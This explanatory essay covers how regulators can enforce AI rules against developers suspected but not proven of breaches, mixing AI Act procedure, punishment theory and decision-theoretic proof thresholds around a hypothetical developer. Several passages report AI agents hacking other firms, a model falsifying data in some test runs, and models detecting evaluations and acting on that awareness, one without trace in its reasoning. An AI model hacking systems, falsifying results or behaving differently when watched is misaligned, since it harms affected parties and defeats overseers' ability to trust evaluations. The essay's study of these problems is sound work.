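# Enforcing AI rules against developers when non-compliance is suspected but not proven

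## What can a regulator do to a developer it only suspects?

Officials in the European Union (EU) and the United States often have to decide what to do about an AI developer before they can prove it has broken the law. A developer is a company that trains an AI model and makes it available (EU law says "provider"). In the EU, national authorities and the European Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on AI. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). In the United States, state attorneys general have opened their own investigations.

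In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield sells access to a new model. A regulator runs the model through 500 simulated security exercises, and in nine of them the model breaks into computers it has no permission to access. A week later, a former Larkfield engineer writes to the regulator that managers cut safety testing before release from six weeks to two. Larkfield's lawyers deny everything, replying that the regulator set up the exercises badly, that the engineer left after a quarrel over pay, and that two weeks of testing was plenty. The regulator risks leaving a dangerous model in public use while it delays, but it also risks driving away Larkfield's customers for no reason if it orders the model offline.

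### The possible actions

The regulator has more options than shutting the model down or leaving it alone. The table lists them only roughly in order of severity, because a short restriction can hurt a company with one product more than a fine hurts a large company.

| Action | What the regulator does | Past breach or future danger? | Can the regulator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Asks for documents and answers by a deadline | Either; the aim is to find out | Mostly, though it cannot unlearn a trade secret |
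| Model evaluation | Tests the model, or appoints experts to test it | Either; the aim is to find out | Mostly |
| Interim restriction | Limits the model's use until it decides the case | Future danger | On paper; lost sales stay lost |
| Licence refusal or suspension | Withholds or pauses permission to operate | Usually future danger; suspension may also answer a breach | Yes, but a rival may have taken the market |
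| Exclusion from public contracts | Stops government bodies from buying | Either | Yes for future contracts, rarely for those already lost |
| Fine | Takes money | Past breach | Largely; it can repay the money |
| Withdrawal of a model | Takes the model off the market | Usually future danger | Poorly; customers will have moved elsewhere |

More severe actions are not always harder to reverse. A fine is near the bottom of the table but is among the easiest actions to reverse, while a "temporary" restriction can do damage that no later ruling can repair. Lawyers therefore classify these actions by purpose as well as severity. A penalty, such as a fine, is a burden that a regulator imposes because of a past breach. A precautionary measure is a restriction to prevent harm, without a finding of blame. An interim measure is a temporary order that the regulator makes before it decides the case.

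The mildest steps need very little suspicion. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and to use its formal powers only if those are not enough. Under *Article 91*, it can request any information it needs to assess compliance, provided the request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool for reports like the Larkfield engineer's letter.

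American officials have made similar demands. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California went further and served a subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Neither step required a finding that OpenAI had broken a law.

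If documents don't settle whether a developer has complied, *Article 92* lets European Commission staff or independent experts evaluate the model, through a software connection or by other means, including access to source code. The Commission can then use *Article 93* to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is formally a request, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also close a case without deciding whether the developer broke the rules. During talks with the AI Office, the developer of a model that poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, can offer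 commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter.

Licences and public contracts work differently because the developer is asking the state for something. The AI Act has no licence for general-purpose models. The nearest equivalent is the assessment that high-risk AI systems must undergo before they enter the EU market. Marcelin notes that any outside assessor must be independent of the developer. The state can exclude a developer from public contracts without a licensing law, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

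Fines have the most explicit conditions. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer only after finding that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The EU's Court of Justice can afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

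One lawsuit can serve both purposes. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office seeks civil penalties for past conduct, as well as an injunction and abatement, which are court orders to stop a harmful practice and remove its causes. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", the legal phrase for what a party believes but has not yet proved.

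### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever the regulator decides about Larkfield, there are four possible results.

| | The regulator acts | The regulator does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield broke the rules** (guilty) | Correct enforcement | Missed violation (false negative) |
| **Larkfield complied** (innocent) | Wrongful enforcement (false positive) | Correct restraint |

With the same evidence, a regulator can usually miss fewer violators only by acting against more compliant developers, and vice versa. Suppose it acts against every developer whose model breaks into a forbidden computer even once in 500 exercises. It will catch more violators, but it will also act against careful developers whose models had one bad run. If it waits for twenty break-ins, it will spare the careful developers but miss some violators. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is, but better evidence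 can make both rarer.

The two errors also differ in who notices them. A developer that suffers wrongful enforcement knows it and can hire lawyers, but people put at risk by a missed violation may never learn of it, or may learn only after the harm. A regulator that counts its mistakes by the appeals it loses will therefore overlook missed violations.

The table fits penalties better than precautionary measures, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer followed every rule. A regulator that restricts such a model burdens an innocent company but is right about the danger.

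### Who must prove what, and when the developer may answer

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. Suppose gaps in the records mean nobody can establish how thoroughly Larkfield tested its model. Larkfield wins if the regulator has the burden of proof, but loses if Larkfield has to show that its testing was adequate.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to establish a fact. In most civil cases, American courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while in criminal cases they require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A regulator that is 70% sure of a breach would meet the civil standard but fall far short of the criminal one.

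Notice means telling the developer what the regulator suspects, in enough detail for it to reply. Larkfield can respond to the logs of the nine bad runs, but not to a bare claim that "the model is unsafe". A hearing is the chance to reply, in writing or in person, to someone who can change the outcome. It can take place before the measure takes effect (a prior hearing) or only afterwards (a later hearing). Exigency is urgency specific enough to justify acting before a hearing. A model currently attacking a hospital's network would qualify, but a general worry about AI would not. The harder cases lie in between, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic made deciding them a practical problem.

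In American law, procedural due process is the constitutional duty to give fair notice and a fair hearing before taking away liberty or property. The EU counterpart is the right to be heard, which lets a party know the case against it and answer before the decision. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer preliminary findings, which state its suspicions in writing, and let the developer respond. Larkfield may also point out that the regulator took no action against a rival whose model failed the same exercise. That argument would rely on equal treatment, the rule that comparable cases be handled alike unless there is a good reason to treat them differently.

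### Why compliance is hard to prove

Most of the important duties on AI developers, unlike a speed limit, don't set a number that a regulator can measure against. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". California likewise alleges that OpenAI lacked the safeguards necessary to "adequately protect the public". Two people can agree on every fact about Larkfield's two weeks of testing and still disagree about whether the testing was adequate.

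Codes of practice narrow the gap, since a developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. A developer that follows neither a code nor an official standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", so its compliance again depends on what counts as adequate. The scope of the rules can also be unclear. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the AI Office began looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other firms, lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents.

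The developer holds most of the evidence. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) write in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that outsiders usually cannot see the choice of data, the model's architecture and weights (the numbers that training produces), or the training procedure. Trade-secret protection often keeps these hidden. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. An uninformative reply is ambiguous evidence, because it can come from a guilty company or from a cautious legal department. EU law partly addresses this by letting the Commission fine a developer for withholding or misstating information, even when the Commission cannot prove the breach it first suspected. But the developer may not have the information either. According to California, OpenAI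 has said that it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face.

A regulator can get around some of this secrecy by testing the model directly, but test results vary with the sample and the set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a test in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If each task is an independent draw, an outside tester with 1,000 such tasks would see no serious flags about 53% of the time for Astra and 26% of the time for Sol, so a clean result would be weak evidence about either model.

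The set-up can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. It found them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A regulator and a developer could therefore quote very different figures, both accurate. Testers also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. A regulator therefore has to check defences like Larkfield's complaint that the exercise was badly built.

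Singh and colleagues also prove that, for some rules, a regulator who sees only a model's behaviour can't design a licensing scheme that deters every violator and keeps every compliant developer. Suppose a rule requires a medical model to be right more than 60% of the time for men and for women. Larkfield has one model that scores 90% for men and 50% for women, and another with the scores reversed, so both fail. If Larkfield answers each question with one of the two at random, the service averages 70% for each group and passes, though neither model has improved. The regulator could prevent this by rejecting every result that such a mixture might produce, but then it would also reject an honest developer whose single model scores 70% for everyone. In the setting they analyse, a scheme can avoid both errors only if any random mixture of failing results also counts as failing, and checklists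 of several requirements typically don't meet that condition.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS, describes the worry that a model may present itself as more honest or cooperative than it would be in use, particularly if it infers that it must look safe to be released. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

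Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But across Apollo's tests, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The forum overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites outside reviews that reported the same problem in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also describes a later model, Mythos, that acted on such awareness without any trace of it in its written reasoning, so counts based on that reasoning may be too low.

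Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the UK institute's hacking challenges might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, those attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The same doubt applies to the nine bad runs in Larkfield's case. The institute could not yet say how far suspecting a simulation had influenced Astra's actions, and was running further experiments to find out.

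## Why is it wrong to punish an innocent developer, and when is a restriction not a punishment?

When the evidence is this uncertain, a regulator that acts on suspicion will sometimes act against a developer that followed the rules. Almost everyone agrees that a state shouldn't punish the innocent, but philosophers disagree about why. Their reasons matter because some apply to companies much better than others do, and because they count less against restrictions that aren't punishments.

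### Why the state may punish only the guilty

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, whether or not any good comes of it. For them, guilt is what justifies punishment, so nothing can justify punishing an innocent person. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the philosopher John Rawls (1955) quotes the retributivist F. H. Bradley, who called punishment for any reason other than desert "a gross immorality, a crying injustice". A milder retributivist can hold that the state may punish only the guilty without holding that it must punish all of them.

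Utilitarians judge punishment by its consequences. They regard all suffering as bad, even a murderer's, and accept punishment only if it prevents something worse. Critics object that this would sometimes justify framing an innocent person. Rawls uses a 1947 example from E. F. Carritt, in which there is a wave of very cruel crimes and the police can't catch any of the criminals. Hanging an innocent man would deter further crimes, provided everyone believed he was guilty. In the version usually associated with H. J. McCloskey, a sheriff can prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent man.

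A regulator could face the same temptation. Suppose three developers have secretly cut their safety testing, and the regulator can't prove it against any of them. It fabricates a case against Larkfield, which tested properly, and the frightened industry starts testing again. Fewer people are hurt as a result, but most of us would still say the regulator wronged Larkfield.

Rule-utilitarians reply that we should assess the consequences of general rules, rather than of each act. Rawls applies this to framing innocent people by imagining an institution called "telishment", in which senior judges and officials may convict an innocent man whenever they think it would benefit society. The scheme depends on secrecy, so nobody could check whether these officials were acting within their powers. Citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty, and would fear being next. Rawls concludes that a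 utilitarian justification for telishment is "most unlikely". Binder and Smith's *Framed* similarly defends Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, arguing that he mainly wanted to design a government that the public could trust to pursue its interests, which rules out deceiving the public.

*A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (McCloskey, 1965) argues that rule-utilitarianism does no better than act-utilitarianism. It treats whether a punishment is just as a separate and more basic question than whether it is useful. Utilitarians reply that the counterexamples, such as a sheriff framing an innocent person to prevent a riot, are fanciful. That is a fair point about such examples, but it leaves the protection of the innocent dependent on how institutions usually behave.

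H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, thought the two camps were answering different questions. One is why we punish at all, which he called the general justifying aim of punishment. The other is whom we may punish, which he called distribution. Hart agreed with the utilitarians that the aim is to reduce future wrongdoing, but with the retributivists that we may punish only offenders. Course notes from Pomona College discuss his most extreme illustration, the Nazi laws that forbade helping people of certain races. Hart argued that even under such laws, punishing people who had not broken them would be a further injustice. "Innocent" therefore means innocent of breaking the law. If Larkfield's two weeks of testing were reckless but legal, a regulator may criticise the company and ask for a stricter law, but it may not fine Larkfield under the existing one.

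Hart also needed a reason to limit punishment to offenders. Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility* that Hart found this reason in freedom. If the state punishes only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey, everyone can plan their lives to avoid punishment. Hart accepted that an extreme emergency might override this rule, but he thought that a state that overrides it gives up something different in kind from the good it hopes to achieve. *Innocence Lost*, a paper on the same problem, distinguishes forfeiting a right from having it infringed. On this view, a state with an overwhelming reason to punish an innocent person would still infringe a right that the person had never forfeited.

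Gardner points out that, in Hart's theory, guilt removes an objection to punishing someone but is not itself a reason to punish them. Gardner considers this a gap in Hart's defence of punishment, but it fits regulation rather well. If the European Commission closes a case in exchange for a developer's commitments, it has done nothing unfair on Hart's view, provided the commitments reduce the danger. A strict retributivist might still complain that a guilty company has escaped punishment.

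### Ten guilty people for one innocent

Framing someone is deliberate, whereas most wrongful enforcement is a mistake. Any system of punishment will sometimes punish innocent people, so forbidding any risk of this would mean abolishing punishment. A practical rule therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable.

The most famous answer comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". O'Toole (2015), in *Investigate quote?*, gives an earlier and stricter version by the judge John Fortescue, who around 1470 preferred to let twenty guilty men escape death than to have one innocent man executed. Such a ratio can be read as the number of guilty people we should be willing to free to spare one innocent person. On this reading, Blackstone's ratio supports a stricter rule of evidence if it would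 free eight guilty defendants for each innocent one spared, but not if it would free twelve. Nobody has derived the figure of ten, and Halvorsen (2004), in *Is it Better that Ten Guilty Persons Go Free*, warns against taking any particular number literally.

*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that the ratio became prominent largely because death was the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history is no compelling reason to keep it today. A regulator that fines an innocent developer can repay the fine, with interest if the law allows. Letting the guilty escape may also do more harm than Blackstone assumed, because a developer that goes free may keep a dangerous model in front of millions of users, far more people than a burglar could rob.

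This last point is weaker than it looks, however, because a regulator can protect those users without punishing Larkfield. It can restrict the model while it investigates, and decide on a fine once it has better evidence. Blackstone's preference for letting the guilty escape punishment is easier to accept when the regulator can still restrict what they do.

### Can a company be innocent in the way that matters?

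A company can't suffer, go to prison or worry about its trial, so arguments about punishing innocent people might seem irrelevant to it.

The people behind a company can suffer, though. If a regulator wrongly fines Larkfield or takes its only model offline, engineers may lose their jobs, investors lose money and customers lose a service they rely on. Public blame does damage too. Larkfield has only twelve people, so colleagues and future employers will know who ran the safety tests. Announcing that the company "negligently endangered the public" comes very close to blaming those individuals.

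But the argument from staff and investors would also count against punishing guilty companies. Most of their employees are innocent too, and can lose their jobs just as easily because of a correct fine. Prison raises a similar problem, because it hurts the prisoner's family. Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory* suggests that the state harms the family without punishing them, because it expresses no hostility towards them. The same distinction applies to Larkfield's receptionist. Harm to bystanders is a reason to keep all sanctions proportionate, and it is a special objection to wrongful enforcement only because there is no breach to justify the harm.

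Other arguments don't depend on anyone's feelings. Hart's argument about fair opportunity fits companies well, since they plan, take legal advice and spend money to avoid penalties. Rawls's comparison of punishment to a price system fits them even better. Suppose a regulator fines 60% of violators and 10% of compliant developers €15 million each. Complying then reduces Larkfield's chance of a fine by 50 percentage points, saving it €7.5 million on average, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that amount on compliance. If the regulator becomes careless and fines 40% of compliant developers, the average saving falls to €3 million, so wrongful fines make the rules less effective as well as less fair.

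There are still good reasons to give a company less protection than a person. Investors choose to take business risks and can usually spread their money across several companies. The law also treats corporate guilt differently. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025), trying a dead person violates the right to a fair trial, but when one company absorbs another and continues its business, a state may fine it for the absorbed company's breach. This suggests that corporate guilt is not a matter of personal desert. And if a regulator demands near-certainty before it acts against a company, members of the public bear the risk, and they can suffer in a way a company cannot.

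The retributivist argument therefore applies only weakly to companies, while the arguments from fair opportunity and incentives apply almost fully. A developer that complied has a strong claim not to be penalized, but a much weaker claim to the very wide margin of safety against wrongful punishment that Blackstone wanted for people who could be hanged.

### What makes a measure a punishment?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from other burdens because it expresses condemnation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* lists some of what Feinberg called "nonpunitive penalties", including parking tickets and demotions. A parking ticket costs the driver money without condemning them. Pomona College's *Feinberg’s expressive theory* describes how Feinberg used this idea to expose governments that punish people under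 another name and so avoid the usual legal safeguards. One example was the United States depriving communists of benefits.

Quarantine is the usual model for a restriction without blame. A traveller who may have caught a dangerous disease has done nothing wrong, but most people accept that the state may keep her at home for a while. Officials need evidence that she may be infectious, not that she has behaved badly. They should restrict her no more than the danger requires, release her when it has passed, and avoid treating her as a criminal. Many people also think the public should share the burden, since she bears it for everyone's benefit.

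Even if most people in quarantine turn out to be healthy, officials acted reasonably on the evidence they had at the time. The same is true if a regulator restricts Larkfield's model after the nine break-ins and later tests show that the model is safe. Larkfield was innocent throughout, but the restriction was not a punishment, and it may not have been a mistake.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A traveller usually doesn't choose to be exposed to a disease, whereas Larkfield built the model and profits from it, so Larkfield has less reason to complain about bearing some of the cost of checking it. Doctors also know roughly how long an infection takes to appear, but nobody knows how many clean test runs would prove a model safe, especially if the model can recognise a test. A temporary restriction could therefore last indefinitely unless the regulator sets a time limit or decides in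 advance what evidence would end it.

European human rights law has to draw this line in practice. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone facing a "criminal charge" special protections, including the presumption of innocence. Governments could get around this by calling a punishment "administrative", so the European Court of Human Rights looks past the name. It uses three tests, known as the Engel criteria after a 1976 case about military discipline in the Netherlands:

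1. How does national law classify the offence? If the answer is "criminal", that settles the matter. If not, the court goes on to the other tests.
2. What is the nature of the offence? The court considers, among other things, whether the rule binds people generally, whether it aims to punish or deter, and whether any penalty depends on a finding of guilt.
3. How severe is the maximum penalty?

Either the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty can make a charge criminal on its own, and the court may weigh them together if neither is clear alone. In Engel, the court treated a possible committal to a disciplinary unit for several months as criminal, but not two days of strict arrest.

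Feinberg's approach and the court's can give different answers about whether a measure is a punishment. Feinberg looks for condemnation, so he doesn't count parking tickets as punishment, whereas the court gives great weight to deterrence and has treated even minor traffic fines as criminal.

### A fine, a suspension and a label

A large fine is the easiest case to classify as a punishment. In 2003 Italy's competition authority fined Menarini, a company that sold diabetes tests, €6 million for taking part in a price-fixing cartel. The authority said the fine should deter every pharmaceutical company, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Affaire A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011). According to Berrisch (2014), the court treated the fine as a criminal charge, although a regulator had imposed it and nobody could have gone to prison. The court accepted that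 a regulator may impose such a fine, as long as a court can then review the decision fully. Berrisch adds that the EU's Court of Justice used essentially the same reasoning in *Schindler*.

A fine under the AI Act would very probably count as criminal too, because it could be large and depends on a finding of fault. It would also meet Feinberg's test, since finding a developer at fault means blaming it. Larkfield might still get weaker protection than a murder defendant. According to the court's guide, the criminal protections need not apply with full strictness outside the traditional core of criminal law, for example to tax surcharges.

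A temporary suspension is harder to classify. The closest precedent is the case of Alain Escoubet, who crashed his car in Brussels in June 1994. A prosecutor presumed that he had been drunk and ordered the immediate withdrawal of his driving licence. Escoubet got it back six days after handing it over. The alcohol charges later failed. One court rejected his blood test because the doctor had used the wrong equipment, and an appeal court accepted that the smell on his breath could have come from alcohol-free beer. The appeal court convicted him only of other offences connected with the crash.

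In *Case of Escoubet v. Belgium* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held by fourteen votes to three that Article 6 did not apply to the withdrawal of the driving licence. It called the withdrawal a "precautionary measure" that required no finding of guilt and took a potentially dangerous driver off the road in an emergency. It also pointed out that a prosecutor could keep a licence for 15 days, or 45 in special circumstances, while a criminal court could normally disqualify a driver for up to five years. The three dissenting judges agreed that the withdrawal was preventive, but they thought it implied an accusation and that a preventive purpose did not justify leaving out procedural safeguards.

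If a regulator suspends Larkfield's model for two weeks while it repeats the 500 exercises, the case looks much like Escoubet's. The suspension starts to look like a penalty if it has no end date, continues after the model has passed, or is used by the regulator to bargain with the developer. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), the court treated a prosecutor's letter to a businessman as a criminal charge. The prosecutor had told him that his shop would close and asked him to pay a settlement to avoid prosecution.

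The comparison with Escoubet has limits, because he lost the use of his car for less than a week, while Larkfield could lose most of its customers if it were offline for two weeks. But severe consequences for a business don't always make a measure criminal. In *Müller-Hartburg v. Austria* (2013), the court held that disciplinary proceedings against a lawyer were not criminal, even though they could end with his removal from the register of lawyers, partly because the rules applied only to members of a profession. A government could make a similar argument about rules that apply only to AI developers, although competition fines show that business rules can still be criminal in nature.

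The two approaches differ most over public labels. Suppose a government announces that Larkfield is a "security risk", but takes no money from it and leaves its model online. If the government describes a specific flaw, such as a way for attackers to steal users' files, the announcement is closer to a product warning than a punishment. If it implies that Larkfield's managers are disloyal or can't be trusted, it is condemning them, and Feinberg would have good reason to suspect a disguised punishment.

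The Engel criteria may offer Larkfield little help. According to the court's guide, a public finding that an elected official had a conflict of interest was not a criminal matter. But the court found that proceedings against people accused of lying about their past work for communist-era security services could be criminal, partly because those people faced long bans from certain professions. These cases concern individuals and public office, so they give only a rough indication of how the court would treat a company. They suggest that a label is more likely to count as a punishment if the government attaches a long exclusion to it. A label alone could seriously harm a developer's reputation and still fall outside the criminal protections, though other law may offer a remedy.

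### Penalties without fault

Strict liability means that a person or company can be liable for breaking a rule even if they took every reasonable precaution. Suppose a law imposes a fixed charge on any developer whose model breaks into someone else's computer. A developer called Larkfield tests carefully, hires outside experts and fixes every problem they find. If its model breaks into a hospital's network anyway, Larkfield still has to pay the charge.

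Holding Larkfield strictly liable is different from wrongful enforcement, because Larkfield did break the rule. The regulator still has to show that the break-in happened and that Larkfield's model caused it, but doesn't have to show that Larkfield was careless.

That is a large practical advantage when the developer holds most of the evidence about its own testing. Strict liability also encourages developers to do more than the minimum a court would call reasonable, and to delay a release if they can't make a model safe enough. The British social scientist Barbara Wootton went much further and argued that strict liability should be the normal rule in criminal law. She thought the purpose of the law was to prevent harm, and that an offender's state of mind mattered mainly when deciding how to keep them from doing it again.

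Hart saw strict liability as a sacrifice of principle, because under it the state will sometimes punish people who could not have avoided breaking the law. This objection is weaker when the liability falls on AI developers rather than ordinary people. A pedestrian can't stay out of public places for life, but Larkfield can decide not to release a model, or can set aside money for accidents. If it knows about the rule in advance, it has a fair opportunity to avoid the charge.

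Feinberg's theory helps explain why people tolerate strict liability for fines but not for imprisonment. A modest fixed charge can work like a parking ticket or an insurance premium, while imprisonment always expresses condemnation. By the same reasoning, a strict liability charge on Larkfield should be predictable and limited, and the regulator shouldn't announce it as proof of wrongdoing. The largest fines under the AI Act would be hard to present as that kind of charge. But liability for those fines isn't strict, so a careful developer whose model still broke a rule would have a defence against a fine, though not against a request to withdraw the model.

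## How sure must a regulator be, and who must supply the proof?

Even under strict liability, a regulator has to show that a developer broke a rule. It will seldom be certain, so it has to decide how probable a breach must be before it acts. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, that threshold depends on how much damage would come from acting against a compliant developer and how much from failing to act against one that broke the rule.

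### A threshold from the costs of error

Call the probability that Larkfield broke the rules p, the cost of wrongful enforcement F, and the cost of a missed violation M. If the regulator acts, there is a probability of 1 − p that Larkfield was complying, so the average cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × F. If the regulator does nothing, the average cost is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

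Suppose that taking Larkfield's model offline would cost €200 million if Larkfield had complied, counting lost sales, lost jobs and the trouble to customers. Leaving it online would cost €1,800 million if Larkfield had not complied. The regulator should then act if it thinks the probability of non-compliance is above 200 / (200 + 1,800), or 10%, even if it thinks Larkfield has probably complied. If we swap the two figures, the threshold is 90%.

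The threshold of proof depends only on the ratio between the two costs. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes therefore don't justify a strict standard of proof, because multiplying both costs by ten leaves the threshold unchanged.

*Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) reports that John Kaplan and Alan Cullison independently developed this approach in the late 1960s. They applied it to criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* links to the usual civil standard.

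The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on which cases reach the regulator and how good the evidence is, as well as on the threshold of proof. In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, DeKay (1996) calls it simply incorrect to believe that a 91% threshold will produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction, as Blackstone wanted. If a regulator applies that threshold to 100 cases, each with a 95% probability of guilt, it will act in all of them. It will wrong about five compliant developers and miss no violations.

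Critics also complained that Kaplan's formula leaves out the value of correct verdicts. Jellema gives an example from R. Erik Lillquist, who scored a correct acquittal at 0, a correct conviction at 1, a wrongful acquittal at −1 and a wrongful conviction at −10. The threshold then falls from 91% to 83%. Other reasonable scores for correct verdicts put it between 55% and 95%, even if everyone agrees that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

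A regulator can deal with this by measuring each error against the correct decision in the same situation. F is then how much worse it is to restrict a compliant Larkfield than to leave it alone, and M is how much worse it is to leave a non-compliant Larkfield alone than to restrict it. In Lillquist's example, F is 10 and M is 2, which gives 10/12, the same 83%. The formula now covers all four outcomes, though the disagreement about what they are worth remains.

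### Reversible measures and speculative catastrophes

Kaplow thinks this sort of calculation suits decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug. These decisions resemble a doctor's decision about surgery, which depends on how likely the patient is to be ill and on how much the operation would help a sick patient or hurt a healthy one. The doctor might therefore recommend surgery when the chance of illness is 45%, or advise against it when the chance is above 50%. Similarly, a regulator that restricts Larkfield's model is deciding whether people should go on using it next month. A fine is harder to analyse because its main purpose is to influence developers before they break a rule.

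The threshold is usually lower for a measure that the regulator can reverse, because a mistake does less damage. Suppose the regulator repeats the 500 exercises over two weeks and meanwhile blocks only the feature that lets Larkfield's model run programs on its own. The block costs €10 million if Larkfield is innocent and prevents €190 million of harm if the model is dangerous, so the threshold is 5%, half the threshold for taking the model offline. Similarly, the European Commission can order interim measures in a competition case on a "prima facie" finding of a breach, meaning one that looks sound at first sight.

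But M also falls, because a two-week block can prevent only two weeks of harm. A shorter measure lowers the threshold only if it reduces F by a larger proportion than M. If Larkfield's customers would leave for good after a single day offline, a one-day shutdown would do nearly as much damage as a permanent one but prevent almost no harm.

With a 5% threshold for restricting developers, about nineteen in twenty of those who barely meet it will be innocent. That is acceptable if the restriction is mild and ends when the regulator promised, but hard to defend if a two-week restriction lasts six months.

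The formula becomes unreliable when M is a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. Suppose an official argues that a model like Larkfield's could do €10 trillion of damage. If the regulator puts that figure straight into the formula, the threshold is about 0.002%. Every developer would exceed it from the start, so the evidence would make no difference.

The official has treated the worst outcome as if it always followed from a breach. M should be the average harm that the restriction would prevent if Larkfield is guilty, so the regulator must multiply the €10 trillion by the chance that the breach would lead to disaster and the restriction would stop it. If that chance is one in 10,000, M is €1 billion and the threshold is about 17%. If it is one in a million, M is €10 million and the threshold is about 95%. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, experts may have no good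 way to choose between these estimates, so a regulator could use the formula to justify almost any decision.

Regulators should still consider possible catastrophes, but they should be able to describe how a breach would lead to the harm and have evidence for some of the steps, such as the nine break-ins in Larkfield's case. They should also look for large harms that enforcement could cause. If hospitals use Larkfield's model to find weaknesses in their own networks, withdrawing it could make a serious attack more likely. And if Larkfield's customers would move to a rival model with the same flaw, withdrawing Larkfield's would prevent very little harm.

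### What a positive test is worth

A threshold helps only if the regulator can estimate p, and it is easy to overestimate p after a positive test. Suppose two of 40 developers are breaking the rules, and the regulator has a test that flags 90% of violators and 10% of compliant developers. A flagged developer is about 32% likely to be a violator, though many people would guess about 90%.

| | Breaking the rules | Complying | Share breaking the rules |
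|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Flagged by one test | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 1.62 | 0.38 | 81% |

The figures are averages, which is why they can include fractions such as 1.8 developers. The share is low because compliant developers outnumber violators by 19 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate can flag more compliant developers than there are violators. Each positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, taking them from 1:19 to 9:19 after one positive test and 81:19 after two.

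One positive test is therefore enough for a measure with a 10% threshold, but a measure with a 90% threshold needs three independent positives, which would raise the probability of a breach to about 97%. A developer that passes the first test has only about a 0.6% chance of being in breach.

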